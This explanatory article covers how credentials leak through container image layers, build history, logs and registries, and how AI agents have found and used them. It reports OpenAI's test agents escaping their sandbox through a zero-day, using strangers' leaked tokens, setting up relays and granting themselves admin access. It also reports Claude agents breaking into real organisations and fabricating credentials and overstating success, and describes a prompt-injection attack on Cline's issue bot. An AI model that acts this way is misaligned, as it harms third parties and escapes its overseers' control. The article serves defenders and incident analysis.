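# AI agents and exposed credentials in cloud and build infrastructure

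## Container images, registries, build pipelines and AI agents

Automated systems build and deliver much of the software on the internet. Developers write source code, a build pipeline turns the code into a package, a registry stores the package, and computers rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google fetch it and run it. At each handover, one system has to prove to the next that it may act, using a credential such as a password, key or token that the next system accepts as proof of identity. Programmers also call credentials secrets. People often leave them in source code, configuration files, logs and the packages themselves, and anyone who can read the file can usually use the credential.

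Attackers were exploiting exposed credentials well before AI agents could. *Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023), guidance from the US security agencies NSA and CISA, lists exposed secrets among the ways into build pipelines. More recently, AI agents have also found and used such credentials. An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line or a browser, that chooses its own next steps toward a goal. Some agents have used credentials on an attacker's orders, while others have done so without anyone intending it, as in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models and datasets.

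### From source code to a running container

Suppose two developers write a small Python web service that accepts bookings for a restaurant. It keeps the bookings in a database and sends confirmations through an outside e-mail provider.

The code is stored in a source repository, which is shared and keeps a full record of changes, on a hosting service such as GitHub. Each developer logs in with a password, a personal token, an SSH key (a key file used instead of a password) or the cookie that a browser keeps after an earlier login. NSA and CISA list the theft of one of these credentials first among their threat scenarios. A thief can read any code the developer can read, and can change it if the developer has write access. Changing the code is usually more dangerous than reading it, because the next stage runs what the repository contains.

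That stage is the build pipeline, or CI/CD, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes software when its code changes. For the booking service, the pipeline fetches the new code, downloads the Python libraries the code needs, runs the tests, assembles the package, uploads it, and instructs the cloud provider to replace the old version. Nobody is there to type a password at any of these steps, so the pipeline has to hold its own credentials.

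The build pipeline needs a credential to read the source repository, and if that credential leaks, the code is exposed. It may need another for a private library store, which would expose the company's unpublished packages. The credential for uploading to the registry would let an outsider publish software under the restaurant's name. The credential for the cloud account allows whatever its owner permitted, which might be restarting one service or might be reading all stored data and starting new machines.

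How long a leaked cloud credential stays useful depends on its type. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes the usual arrangement, in which developers create a credential at the cloud provider and store a copy with GitHub, and the pipeline presents that copy on every run. This credential works until it expires or somebody revokes it. GitHub's alternative is a token that the cloud provider issues for a single job and that expires automatically. Developers do not always keep credentials in protected storage. According to HashiCorp's *How to close attack vectors for exposed secrets in Docker*, they tend to leave registry logins in the pipeline's configuration files, and a careless logging statement can print a secret into the build log. These are ordinary mistakes, though HashiCorp does sell a product that looks for such leaks.

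The package that the pipeline assembles is a container image, which holds the program and the files it needs. A machine can start running copies of the image, called containers. An image is a stack of layers, each containing the file changes made by one build step. *Understanding the image layers*, from Docker, the company whose software made containers popular, gives an example close to the booking service. From bottom to top, the layers hold basic commands, the Python runtime, a list of required libraries, the libraries themselves and the application's source code. Another Python service can reuse the lower layers, which saves time and storage.

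Docker's *What is an image?* explains that nobody can alter an image layer once it exists; developers can only add changes on top. A password that one build step copies in may therefore remain in the image after a later step deletes it. The image also carries a build history, which records the steps that produced it. The image itself needs no credential, but the build may need one to fetch a private library, and the finished service will need the database password. If a developer writes either into the image, everyone who can download the image has it. The same risk applies to other build artefacts, meaning anything a build produces or leaves behind, such as packages, logs, caches and build records.

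The pipeline sends the image to a registry, a server that stores images or packages and provides them on request. Docker's *What is a registry?* describes a repository as a collection of related images within a registry. The term "repository" is also used for source code, which causes some confusion. A registry can be public, like Docker Hub, or private to one company. Within a repository, a tag is a readable name, such as "latest", that points to a particular image.

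Downloading an image from a public repository generally requires no credential, but a leaked download credential for a private one exposes the image and everything in its layers. A leaked upload credential is worse because its holder can often point an existing tag at a different image, and any machine that later fetches the image by that tag will run the substitute. OpenAI found that one of its agents had used a publicly exposed login to add a new tag to someone's existing repository on an artefact storage platform that the company calls only Organization 1. Similarly, a publishing token for a code library registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, can be used to release a new version of a library to everyone who installs or updates it.

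Finally, the service runs on a cluster in the restaurant's cloud account. A cluster is a group of machines that run containers under common management, usually with a system called Kubernetes. Each machine is a node, and containers run on nodes in small groups called pods. The cluster needs a registry credential to download a private image. The booking program needs the database password and the e-mail provider's key. If the program has to communicate with the cluster's control system, it also needs a service-account token to identify itself.

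A stranger with the database password could read the customers' names and telephone numbers if they could reach the database over the network. The e-mail key would let someone send messages in the restaurant's name. The effect of a leaked service-account token varies most, from almost no access to access to the whole cluster, depending on the permissions an administrator gave it. The node usually has an identity with the cloud provider as well. During the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent with a node's temporary credentials could look up that node and its pod, but its requests for wider listings were refused.

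Kubernetes provides an object called a Secret to keep passwords and keys out of code and images, but its protection is limited. By default, the cluster stores Secrets unencrypted, according to Kubernetes' *Secrets*, and anyone who is allowed to create a pod in one partition of the cluster can read every Secret in that partition. A registry login in a Secret is encoded in a way that anyone can reverse.

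One of these credentials can also give access to others. A token for the source repository may let its holder change the pipeline's instructions, the pipeline holds the cloud credential, and the cloud account contains the cluster where the database password is stored. Until recently, it took a person to recognise what each credential belonged to, try it, and decide where to go next.

### How an agent differs from a script

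A fixed script that searches for passwords looks only in the places, and for the patterns, that its author specified. It misses a password in an oddly named file, and when a login fails in a way its author did not expect, it stops or repeats itself.

An agent works in a loop. The language model receives a goal and a description of its tools, then proposes an action, such as opening a file. The software around the model performs the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action. So an agent may open an oddly named file, infer from the surrounding text which service a password in it belongs to, and change its approach after a failed login. Six agencies from five countries adopted a definition of agentic systems in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Under that definition, the systems combine a model with tools,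 outside data, memory and planning, and they pursue objectives that nobody has fully specified. Some also create other agents to do parts of the work.

People still set an agent's goals, constraints and permissions, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) notes on its website. However, a loosely worded goal leaves room for shortcuts. The agencies' guidance gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart. A script would do this only if somebody had written that step into it.

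An AI agent's permissions matter as much as its ingenuity. A model without tools can only produce text, but an agent with a command line, a network connection and a few credentials can do whatever those allow. Companies now give agents all three for ordinary work such as fixing code or sorting support tickets. An agent can therefore find a leaked credential, and it can also be the source of a leak.

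### Three ways an agent becomes involved in an attack

The cases differ in who, if anyone, wanted the attack. An attacker may direct the agent, an agent may exceed the bounds of a legitimate task, or hostile text or software may turn an agent against its owner.

In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, detected the best-known directed campaign, in which attackers used Claude against a range of organisations. According to AI Magazine (2026), Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work but sometimes made up data and credentials or overstated its success, which left the human operators with false leads. Irregular, a firm that builds hacking tests for AI developers, stresses in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that the operators did not depend on exotic malware, and that a general-purpose model with ordinary security tools could do much of what an advanced intrusion team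 does.

The Hugging Face case involved no attacker. OpenAI wanted its agents to solve hacking exercises inside a sealed environment. The agents got out by exploiting a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to the vendor) in a service they were allowed to use to install packages. They then looked for material that would help them with the exercises.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, Claude did have internet access, and it broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident,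 from January 2026. OpenAI's agents had forced their way through a barrier, whereas Claude used access that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew it had. Both went beyond what the testers intended, but Claude's case is weaker evidence of a model's readiness to break rules.

Hostile text works because a language model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it is processing as text, and may mistake one for the other. Planting instructions in that material is called prompt injection. In February 2026 it was used against Cline, a popular AI coding tool whose developers had an AI bot sorting incoming problem reports on GitHub. The bot mistook the title of one report for an instruction and acted on it, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays a security blog's account. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply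 Chain Attack* (2026) adds that a researcher had published the weakness eight days before an unknown attacker exploited it. The attacker obtained Cline's token for publishing on npm. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that someone used the token to release an altered version, which stayed current for about eight hours and installed a second, legitimate AI agent on users' machines without asking them.

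Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026) distinguishes an agent that finds its own way in from one that an outsider redirects, but observes that the same authority is dangerous in both cases. For a defender, a broad, long-lived cloud key does as much damage however the agent came to use it, but the distinction matters a great deal when judging the AI model or the people responsible for it.

### Degrees of autonomy

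AI systems range in autonomy from models that write a piece of code for a person who does everything else by hand to agents that receive a goal and work on it for days. Early in 2026, that higher level of autonomy still looked out of reach. The International AI Safety Report, as summarised by TechInformed, found that AI could assist at many steps of an attack but that systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. Events in July made that finding out of date.

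Outsiders rarely see the instructions an agent is given, so they infer its autonomy from traces. According to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events, with AI agents doing much of the reading, and attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system on 16 July, some days before OpenAI came forward. The inference was right but not trivial. By Docker's figures, the intruder took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or roughly one every 22 seconds. That speed shows automation, but a simple script can be even faster. The intruder also rebuilt its tools when something failed and continued by another route, which is better evidence of choice. Even from this, the victim could not tell whether a person was setting the goals from a distance. Determining that requires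 the developer's own records of what the agent was told and what it did.

Percentages also call for caution, because "80 to 90 percent" of a campaign could refer to commands, hours or decisions. A person who made only a few of the decisions may still have made the most important ones.

Here, an autonomous intrusion is unauthorised access to a system in which an AI agent chose and carried out most steps without a person directing each one. The access has to succeed. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and got into one company's application, and only the access to that application counts as an intrusion. A campaign can qualify even if a person set its goal. A bot that only carries out an injected instruction does not qualify, because whoever planted the instruction chose the step. Access still counts if the model thought its target was a simulation. That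 belief affects blame, but the organisation had not agreed to the access.

The "most steps" part of the definition is hard to apply to the s1ngularity attack of late summer 2025, in which attackers released malicious versions of Nx, a widely used set of programming tools. The malware was a fixed script that collected credentials from developers' machines and published them on GitHub. It also had any AI tools installed on those machines look for more files worth stealing, as Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* describes. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) treats this as a move beyond simple scripts, which is true of the search, because the AI tools had to judge which files were of interest. But the attackers had settled nearly everything else in advance, including how the malware got in and where the stolen files went. On balance, the attack was a scripted theft with an AI component and falls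 just outside the definition. It would have fallen inside if the AI tools had also decided which of the stolen credentials to try and then used them.

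## Why credentials remain in images and other build artefacts

Developers usually know not to ship a key with their software, so they may delete it before the build finishes. This rarely works in a container image, because a later build step can hide a file that an earlier step added but cannot erase it.

### How a deleted file survives

In the common image format, maintained by the Open Container Initiative, deleting a file leaves it in the lower layer and adds an entry called a whiteout to the new layer, which marks the file as deleted. Quarkslab's *Digging into the OCI Image Specification* describes how a machine starting a container combines the layers from the bottom up and leaves out any file that has a whiteout above it.

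Erasing the file from the lower layer would interfere with how images share layers, because registries identify each layer by a fingerprint of its contents, and any change to the contents would change the fingerprint.

Suppose the restaurant's booking service needs a library from a private package store that requires a key. The first build step copies a file containing the key into the image, so the first layer holds the key in readable form. The second step uses the key to download and install the library. Its layer holds the library but not the key file, because the step didn't change that file. Some tools also save the login in their own settings file, in which case the second layer also holds a copy. The third step deletes the key file, and its layer holds only a whiteout.

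A developer who starts the container will not find the key. But the registry stores all three layers and sends them to anyone who downloads the image, and that person can get the key by reading the first layer on its own.

Combining build steps keeps a credential out of an image only if the same step adds and deletes it, because a layer records only the difference between the state before a step and the state after it. In an example from Cloud Native Now's *Fresh Secrets From The Docks*, a developer copies in a login file for a package registry in one step, then installs the packages and deletes the file in a second. The file remains in the layer created by the first step. Rebuilding without the file produces a clean image, but the old one stays in the image registry until somebody deletes it, and on any machine that has already downloaded it.

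### Values passed in at build time

Developers can also pass the key to the build as a value instead of in a file. Docker offers build arguments, which the build can read, and environment variables, which the finished program can also read. Docker's *Build variables* warns against using either for secrets, because the final image exposes both.

An image keeps environment variables in a small configuration file alongside its layers, because the program needs them at run time. A build argument can also end up in the image's build history, even though it looks temporary. In the Open Container Initiative's format, an entry in that history can include the time of a step, the command that created the layer, and a mark if the step changed no files. A step that creates no layer can therefore still leave its command in the history, along with any key the command contained. Docker's *Build secrets*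 describes a separate mechanism that makes a secret available only while one build instruction runs. Microsoft (2025) shows that a key supplied in this way no longer appears in the history.

Docker also has an automatic check for this mistake, described in *SecretsUsedInArgOrEnv*. It warns developers when the name of a build argument or environment variable suggests sensitive content, so it would presumably miss a password with an innocuous name.

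An outsider can search this metadata more easily than the layers, because anyone can download the configuration file without the rest of the image (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023, *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*). *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk* (Morag, 2025), from the security firm Flare, found that some keys were visible on an image's public web page.

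Even so, most leaked credentials are in the layers. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding secrets, searched 15 million public images in late 2024. In *Fresh from the Docks*, it reported that 99 percent of the secrets it found were only in layers, where a scan of the metadata alone would miss them. Environment variables accounted for 65 percent of the leaks in the metadata.

### Credentials that nobody meant to include

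Unlike the developer in the booking example, the creator of an image often doesn't know that it contains a credential. Developers tend to keep a project's passwords in one settings file while working on their own machines, and Morag found that this file is often included by accident when a build copies the whole project directory.

Some software creates a credential during the build. Dahlmanns and colleagues found that most private keys, which servers, for example, use to prove their identity, had come from commands that ran during the build. Most API keys, which programs present to online services, had entered the images through copied files. About 30 percent of the private keys were in layers where the creator had installed OpenSSH, a common program for remote logins that generates a key for the machine during installation. This gives an ordinary server its own key, but everyone who uses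 a published image gets the same key, and anyone who can download the image can read it.

Images may also contain an entire source repository, including the code's history, so a key that a developer removed from the code years ago can still be in the image. *Stop the Leak* (2025), by Binarly, a security firm that sells secret scanning, examined about 80,000 popular images and found at least one repository in 2,473 of them. Binarly searched the histories of those repositories and found 34 further secrets.

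These accidents are hard to spot. Dahlmanns and colleagues note that an image contains a complete file system and Docker offers no easy way to look through it, whereas GitHub lets people browse the files they have published.

### Packages, logs and build records

A package archive has no layers, but it contains whatever the build put into it. *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (Pagani and Ivanov, 2026), a later Binarly project, describes an open-source project that had shipped a GitHub token inside its Java packages since January 2025. The token gave administrative access to 45 source repositories. Leaving such a token out of the next release does not remove it from earlier releases, which people have already downloaded.

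Build logs can leak credentials on a large scale. In March 2025, attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, a popular add-on for GitHub's pipelines, so that it printed the pipelines' secrets into their logs. Investigators traced the attack to a single leaked access token, according to Morag. Logs can also expose secrets without an attacker's involvement. Vulners' *CVE-2026-7860 Possible information disclosure of environment variables in Vaadin Build Plugins* describes a flaw in build tools for Vaadin, a framework for web applications. Whenever one part of the build failed, the tools wrote every environment variable into the log. Developers are most likely to share a log when a build has failed.

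Artefact repositories, which store a company's packages and images, may keep a record of each build, including the environment variables set when it ran. On 27 July 2026, JFrog published an advisory, CVE-2026-66018, about these records in Artifactory, its repository software. People with permission to read builds could see the environment properties of another repository, potentially including build secrets. *CVE-2026-66018 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), specifies that read access to an ordinary repository was enough to expose the secrets of a protected build. It lists no demonstrated way to use the flaw to alter or disrupt anything.

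JFrog rated the flaw as medium severity. It had already fixed its cloud service, but customers running their own copies of the affected versions (7.146.0 up to 7.146.34, and 7.161.0 up to 7.161.15) had to upgrade. The potential harm depends on what a company's builds kept in their environment variables. If that included an administrator's cloud key, the consequences could be far worse than medium. Upgrading also does not invalidate a key that somebody has already read.

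Build machines also accumulate credentials. Shai-Hulud 2.0, a self-spreading program that infected npm packages in November 2025, collected secrets from thousands of machines. GitGuardian analysed the stolen data, and its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 machines, 59 percent of which ran build pipelines. At least 3,760 of the secrets still worked, and each of those appeared in about eight places on the same machine. All of these machines had installed an infected package, so they may not be typical, but the copies help explain why deleting one file so often fails to remove a credential.

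### How common exposed credentials are

Several groups have searched container images on a large scale. Dahlmanns and colleagues work at a university, while GitGuardian, Flare and Binarly sell products that find leaked secrets. The studies differ too much in what they searched and tested for their results to be read as a single trend.

| Study | Images searched | Secrets found | Did they work? |
|---|---|---|---|
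| Dahlmanns and colleagues | 337,171 images from Docker Hub and open self-hosted registries | In 8.5 percent of images | API keys untested; some private keys in use |
| GitGuardian, late 2024 | 15 million Docker Hub images | 1.2 million | 100,000 of the 500,000 tested |
| Binarly, 2025 | 80,000 popular Docker Hub images | 644 | 53, none of them sensitive |
| GitGuardian, 2025 | Self-hosted registries left open to the internet | 23,000, in 18 percent of images | 15 percent |
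| Morag | Docker Hub uploads from November 2025, total unstated | In 10,456 images | No count |
| Pagani and Ivanov, 2026 | Images from over 90,000 selected Docker Hub accounts | 98,816 candidates | 199 |

Dahlmanns and colleagues chose Docker Hub repositories using search terms, including some from industrial computing, and took one image from each, usually the newest. This gave them 1,388,414 distinct layers. They added 258,889 layers from 8,076 self-hosted registries that could be read without logging in. They found credentials in 8.5 percent of images, nearly double the 4.6 percent that GitGuardian had found in an earlier study of 10,000 images.

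But the 8.5 percent is a poor guide to how many images contain a usable cloud password. The researchers found 52,107 private keys but only 3,158 API keys, and for ethical reasons they did not test any of the API keys. They checked the private keys without logging in, by comparing them with the public keys that servers show to visitors. In October 2022, 275,269 internet hosts relied on 740 of the leaked keys. Pagani and Ivanov made a similar comparison in 2026 and matched 200,262 hosts, but roughly 80,000 of those shared two keys already known from particular network devices, and many of the matching website certificates had expired. A few careless manufacturers can therefore account for many of the hosts, and the danger to each host varies.

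GitGuardian's 2024 scan is better evidence on passwords and API keys, because the company tested whether many of them worked. The company took at most five versions from each repository, searched only layers that developers had created by adding files, and skipped the largest layers. It therefore did not search the layers where Dahlmanns and colleagues had found most of their private keys. GitGuardian found what it classed as secrets in about 3 million images, a fifth of the sample. It confirmed working credentials in 170,000 images, a little over 1 percent of the sample. That is a minimum, because it left about 700,000 secrets untested.

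Morag reports that, in one month of uploads, 10,456 images contained at least one exposed key, and 42 percent of those images held five or more. These figures can't be turned into a rate without the total number of images searched. Morag writes that the finds included live credentials to production systems but does not say how many. The images were also probably not independent. One freelance developer had 70 repositories whose images shared a structure, with dozens of clients' keys in the same file, and an account like that can raise the 42 percent considerably.

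Morag set aside the less serious finds and linked 101 of the remaining 205 Docker Hub accounts to companies. Some were personal accounts of employees or contractors, including one that exposed the secrets of a Fortune 500 company. A company that scans only its own registry would not find leaks in these personal accounts.

Binarly's results are a reason to treat the larger counts with caution. In Binarly's 2025 scan, all 53 working credentials gave access only to public resources or test systems. The 2026 scan found some serious cases. One token gave administrative access to 27 organisations' accounts on Terraform, a service for managing cloud infrastructure, and others would have allowed changes to the source code of well-known open-source projects. But Pagani and Ivanov confirmed only 199 working credentials in 350 terabytes of layers, whereas GitGuardian confirmed 100,000 in about 50 terabytes.

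The results differ partly because the firms searched different users' images. GitGuardian covered about 3 million users, many of them evidently beginners, as the most common repository name was that of a Docker tutorial. Pagani and Ivanov selected popular accounts, large companies, organisations that invite reports of security flaws, and the people who work on those organisations' code. Such organisations have probably cleaned up more of their mistakes. But their 90,000 accounts are 3 percent of 3 million, and a proportional share of GitGuardian's result would be about 3,000 credentials, far more than Binarly's 199. The firms also tested different types of credentials. Binarly's 199 belong to nine types, while GitGuardian's include database logins and others that Binarly did not list. This does not fully explain the gap, because both firms tested Amazon cloud keys, and GitGuardian found more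 than 7,000 that worked while Binarly found five. Owners may have revoked many keys between the two scans, but neither firm has shown that they did.

Commercial interest could push counts of exposed credentials up, because large counts help to sell scanning in general, or down, because small, carefully checked counts help to sell a scanner that raises few false alarms. Binarly promotes its own scanner as raising few false alarms.

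Counts of untested candidate credentials deserve little weight. More than 50,000 of Pagani and Ivanov's 98,816 candidates came from seven files of application data. Dahlmanns and colleagues' most frequent match was a sample Amazon key from a software manual, which appeared 291,949 times before they filtered it out.

Testing whether credentials still work has the opposite weakness, because it misses some that matter. Pagani and Ivanov found images containing temporary pipeline tokens that were valid when the images were published but had expired by the time of the scan, and each new build could publish a fresh one. Many passwords also have no recognisable format, so a scanner often cannot tell which service to test them against. GitGuardian cannot test 1.3 million of the secrets in its customers' records, but it rates about 17,000 of these as critical on other grounds, such as where they were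 found.

### How long exposed credentials keep working

The best-known figure on this question comes from source code rather than images. GitGuardian keeps a set of credentials that it found in public GitHub code and confirmed as working in 2022. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that nearly 70 percent of them still worked in January 2025 and more than 64 percent in January 2026. GitGuardian sometimes describes this as 64 percent of all secrets leaked in 2022, which is wrong because the set excludes credentials that had already stopped working when the company first tested them. If owners kept revoking credentials at the 2025 pace, half of those still working in January 2026 would still work seven or eight years later.

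The only data for images is a snapshot from late 2024, when 60 percent of the working credentials in GitGuardian's Docker Hub scan dated from before that year and 2,053 went back to 2020. Credentials may last longer on Docker Hub than on GitHub, which detects some leaked keys and alerts the companies that issued them. GitGuardian says this is why it found so many working Amazon keys in images.

Developers who notice a leak often take the credential out of public view without revoking it. Morag found that about a quarter of them removed the exposed secret from the image or its metadata within a day or two, but most of those credentials still worked. In his summary, he states that 75 percent of developers who removed a secret failed to revoke it, but he does not explain this figure in his detailed account. GitGuardian saw the same behaviour with self-hosted registries. Around 18 percent of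 the open ones had become inaccessible within weeks of its scan, but in several cases the credentials from them still worked.

Credentials remain in build artefacts partly through negligence and partly because revoking them is risky. A team that revokes a key has to replace it everywhere, and GitGuardian says copies may be in build systems, several source repositories, container images and outside suppliers' systems. If nobody knows where all the copies are, revoking the key may stop a working product, so teams put it off. Until the key is revoked, it works for anyone who presents it, including an AI agent, as GitGuardian noted after the Hugging Face intrusion.

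### Private registries

None of these scans covered registries that require a login, where companies keep most of the software they do not intend to publish. Dahlmanns and colleagues use "private registry" to mean one that a company or individual runs itself, but they could search only those left open. GitGuardian's 2025 scan had the same limit.

The evidence conflicts even for these open registries. Dahlmanns and colleagues found secrets in 6.3 percent of the images there, compared with 9.0 percent on Docker Hub, and suggested that people who can run a registry may understand security better. But they searched only a random selection of layers from each registry, which would lower the rate. GitGuardian found secrets in 18 percent of images on open self-hosted registries, using a different method and a broader definition of a secret. It also found that 60 percent of the cloud credentials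 in those images worked, compared with 47 percent of those in source repositories that companies had also left open. Services run from images, so images are more likely to contain the credentials that the services use.

Source code offers a rough guide to how private images might compare with public ones. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2 percent of the internal source repositories it monitored and in 5.6 percent of the public ones. It attributes the gap to developers taking less care when they believe no outsider will look. The comparison is imperfect because images are not source code, and because the internal repositories presumably belong to GitGuardian's customers, who may have signed up because they already had a problem. Still, the same habits probably affect private images, so an intruder with one registry login could find credentials that no public scan has counted.

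## How AI agents have found and used exposed credentials

In July 2026, an AI agent from the security company Strix recovered a working GitHub token from the build history of a container image more than three years old. The image belonged to Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies. This appears to be the only first-hand public account of an agent taking a credential from build history. OpenAI has disclosed more credential finds than Strix, but none came from build history. Where OpenAI names the source, the credentials were in public pastes and datasets.

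### The Baseten token

Strix, which makes an autonomous hacking agent, was considering Baseten as a supplier. *We wanted to use Baseten for inference* (Schapiro, 2026) says that Strix scans almost all of its suppliers before trusting them with data. Strix gave the agent Baseten's internet domain, but no login or source code. *Ein Token von 2023, gefunden in 25 Minuten* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the case, says that Strix also gave the agent no hint of what to look for.

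The agent listed the machines under the domain and found a partly public image registry. Companies sometimes publish images on purpose, so the agent downloaded one to check whether it held anything private. It found a pair of Amazon keys and tried them, but they no longer worked. It then ran TruffleHog, an open-source secret scanner, and read the image's configuration file. The build history in that file included a command with a GitHub token written out in full. Cornelißen attributes the leak to the common mistake of passing a token to the build as an argument.

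Strix had the token about 25 minutes after starting the agent. Baseten had built the image in March 2023, but the token still worked. The agent checked the account's permissions on GitHub and found that it had administrator rights over the source code of Baseten's main product, the repository that controls the configuration of its clusters, and the repository that delivers its command-line tool to developers. The account could also read and change other private repositories, and one repository it could access contained subfolders named after customers. Schapiro says Strix did not copy that repository or change anything.

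Strix reported the leak late on 13 July. According to Cornelißen's timeline, Baseten made the registry private the next morning, and Strix had to point out that the token still worked. Baseten replaced the token that afternoon, about 17 hours after the report.

It is unclear whether this counts as an autonomous intrusion, because Baseten may have allowed the access. That depends on whether its vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets the rules for outside testers, lets them log in to GitHub with a token found during testing. Schapiro describes the scan as Strix's own routine, not something Baseten had requested.

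Strix sells the agent, and Cornelißen relies on Strix's account. The account is specific enough that Baseten could dispute it if it were wrong, so it is fairly credible as a description of one run. It is much weaker evidence of how often such runs succeed. Schapiro says these supplier checks have "a high rate of finding serious issues", but doesn't give the rate or the number of suppliers.

### Credentials that OpenAI's agents found

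OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion in August 2026. The earliest use of an exposed credential it describes happened two months before the intrusion, in a training run unrelated to hacking.

On 13 May, an agent in an experiment needed a protein database file to complete its task. OpenAI had given the experiment controlled internet access, and the agent searched for the file by name, digital fingerprint and contents. When that failed, it reasoned that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face and searched the site. It then used a Hugging Face user's token, which was already public, to try to find the file. Nobody had asked it to attack anything or look for credentials.

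On 26 May, agents in another research workload found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository. One agent also used a token to set up a small relay on Hugging Face's hosting service that let agents reach other websites. Five minutes later, agents were using the relay to search Google for a file they wanted. Fifteen minutes after that, they had a second relay under a different user's account. The tokens were useful to the agents mainly for acting on the internet under other people's names, and much less for anything the users had stored.

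OpenAI has no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected to the July intrusion. It does not say where the May tokens had been exposed.

By July, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and had broken out of their sealed environment. At 18:14 UTC on 9 July, they found a login for someone's Organization 1 account in a public archive of pastes, which are text snippets that people share online. They pushed a first image to the account at 18:59 and later used the account to stage attacks.

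The next morning, an agent found 14 Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It confirmed that the accounts had write access and posted the tokens on a message board that the agents had improvised inside Artifactory, the software OpenAI had provided so that agents could install packages. The agents wrote their messages as folder names. Agents in later evaluation runs could therefore start with 14 working tokens. The tokens gave access to ordinary users' accounts, but to get into Hugging Face's own systems, the agents also needed to exploit flaws they discovered there.

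In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services in connection with the Hugging Face incident, plus "a few accounts" in other evaluations. The agents used one of the four as a relay and staging path and another to store data. They only read from the remaining two, which played no part in compromising Hugging Face. OpenAI was still reviewing its records, and its later technical report gives no new total, so these numbers are best read as a minimum.

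The difficulty of the tests helps explain why the agents went looking. In OpenAI's own trials, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that agents given longer to work were more likely to join the board. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part, running with reduced safeguards. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent checked that some exposed Hugging Face credentials worked and used them to create a repository.

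### How shared finds became new leaks

Agents in earlier runs left an encrypted signing key they had found, along with the material needed to decrypt it, in a part of Artifactory's storage that could be read without a login. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found both. The key still worked, and the new agents used it to give themselves administrator access again. Of all the finds in OpenAI's account, this is the closest to recovering a credential from a build artefact, although agents rather than developers had left it there.

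Agents have also exposed some of the credentials they found to the open internet. The security firm HiddenLayer examined about eight and a half hours of the Hugging Face intrusion and found that the agents had left an Amazon credential where anyone watching at the time could have collected it. Amazon's systems had issued it two or three hours earlier, and it would have worked for another three or four. The agents left a registry token and a database credential with no expiry date in the same place.

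Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation from September 2026, reconstructed more than 80,000 pieces of the agents' code from a public link-shortening service. The data included Hugging Face keys, and the links had stayed public for over two months. Hugging Face had revoked the keys in July, so this leak probably did little further harm. Hugging Face did not know about these links until the investigators told it, so it would have missed some keys if it had revoked only those it knew were public.

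The investigators also report that one agent labelled server resources and credentials "LOOT". The word is common hacking slang, and the agents were taking a hacking test, so the label is weak evidence of how the model regarded other people's property.

### What agents add to secret scanners

A secret scanner searches text for known patterns, such as the fixed characters that some companies put at the start of their keys. Many scanners also test whether a matching credential still works, as GitGuardian's did on Docker Hub.

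Scanners can also find credentials in obscure places. Pagani and Ivanov found two GitHub credentials with no expiry date in images from a major semiconductor company. One was in a source repository's settings and the other in a database file, and both were linked to private internal repositories. Cloud Native Now warned that attackers, too, could easily automate such searches.

Scanners can also search build history, and several of the large studies of Docker Hub searched image metadata as well as files. Cornelißen argues that a scan limited to the files in Baseten's image would never have found the token, but also says that the faulty build step saved the token in a settings file inside the image. If so, a file scan might have found that copy.

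The Strix agent's main contribution was therefore the work around the match. It found a registry that Strix had not told it about, carried on after the Amazon keys failed, and worked out which repositories the GitHub token gave access to. A programmer could script any one of these steps, but to script the whole search they would have to know in advance that it would lead from a domain name to a registry, then to an image, and finally to GitHub.

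Any scanner with the right pattern could also have picked out the exposed Hugging Face token found on 13 May. But the agent started from a missing protein file, guessed which website the file came from, and recognised that a stranger's token might help to get it, which a scanner would not have done. OpenAI does not describe how its agents searched the pastes and datasets in July, so those finds are poor evidence that agents search better than scanners.

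Reading the surrounding text helps most when pattern matching cannot establish what a credential is for. A match may identify a string as a cloud key without showing whose it is. McDaniel (2026) reports in *GitGuardian Agents Analysis* that 28.65 million secrets were leaked on public GitHub in 2025, far too many for a company to check by hand for its own. GitGuardian now sells AI agents that judge whose a leaked credential is. One leak GitGuardian found was a public repository tied to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, with 844 megabytes of live credentials. GitGuardian has an interest in promoting its agents, but it also built its business on pattern matching, so its decision to add them suggests that pattern matching alone is not enough.

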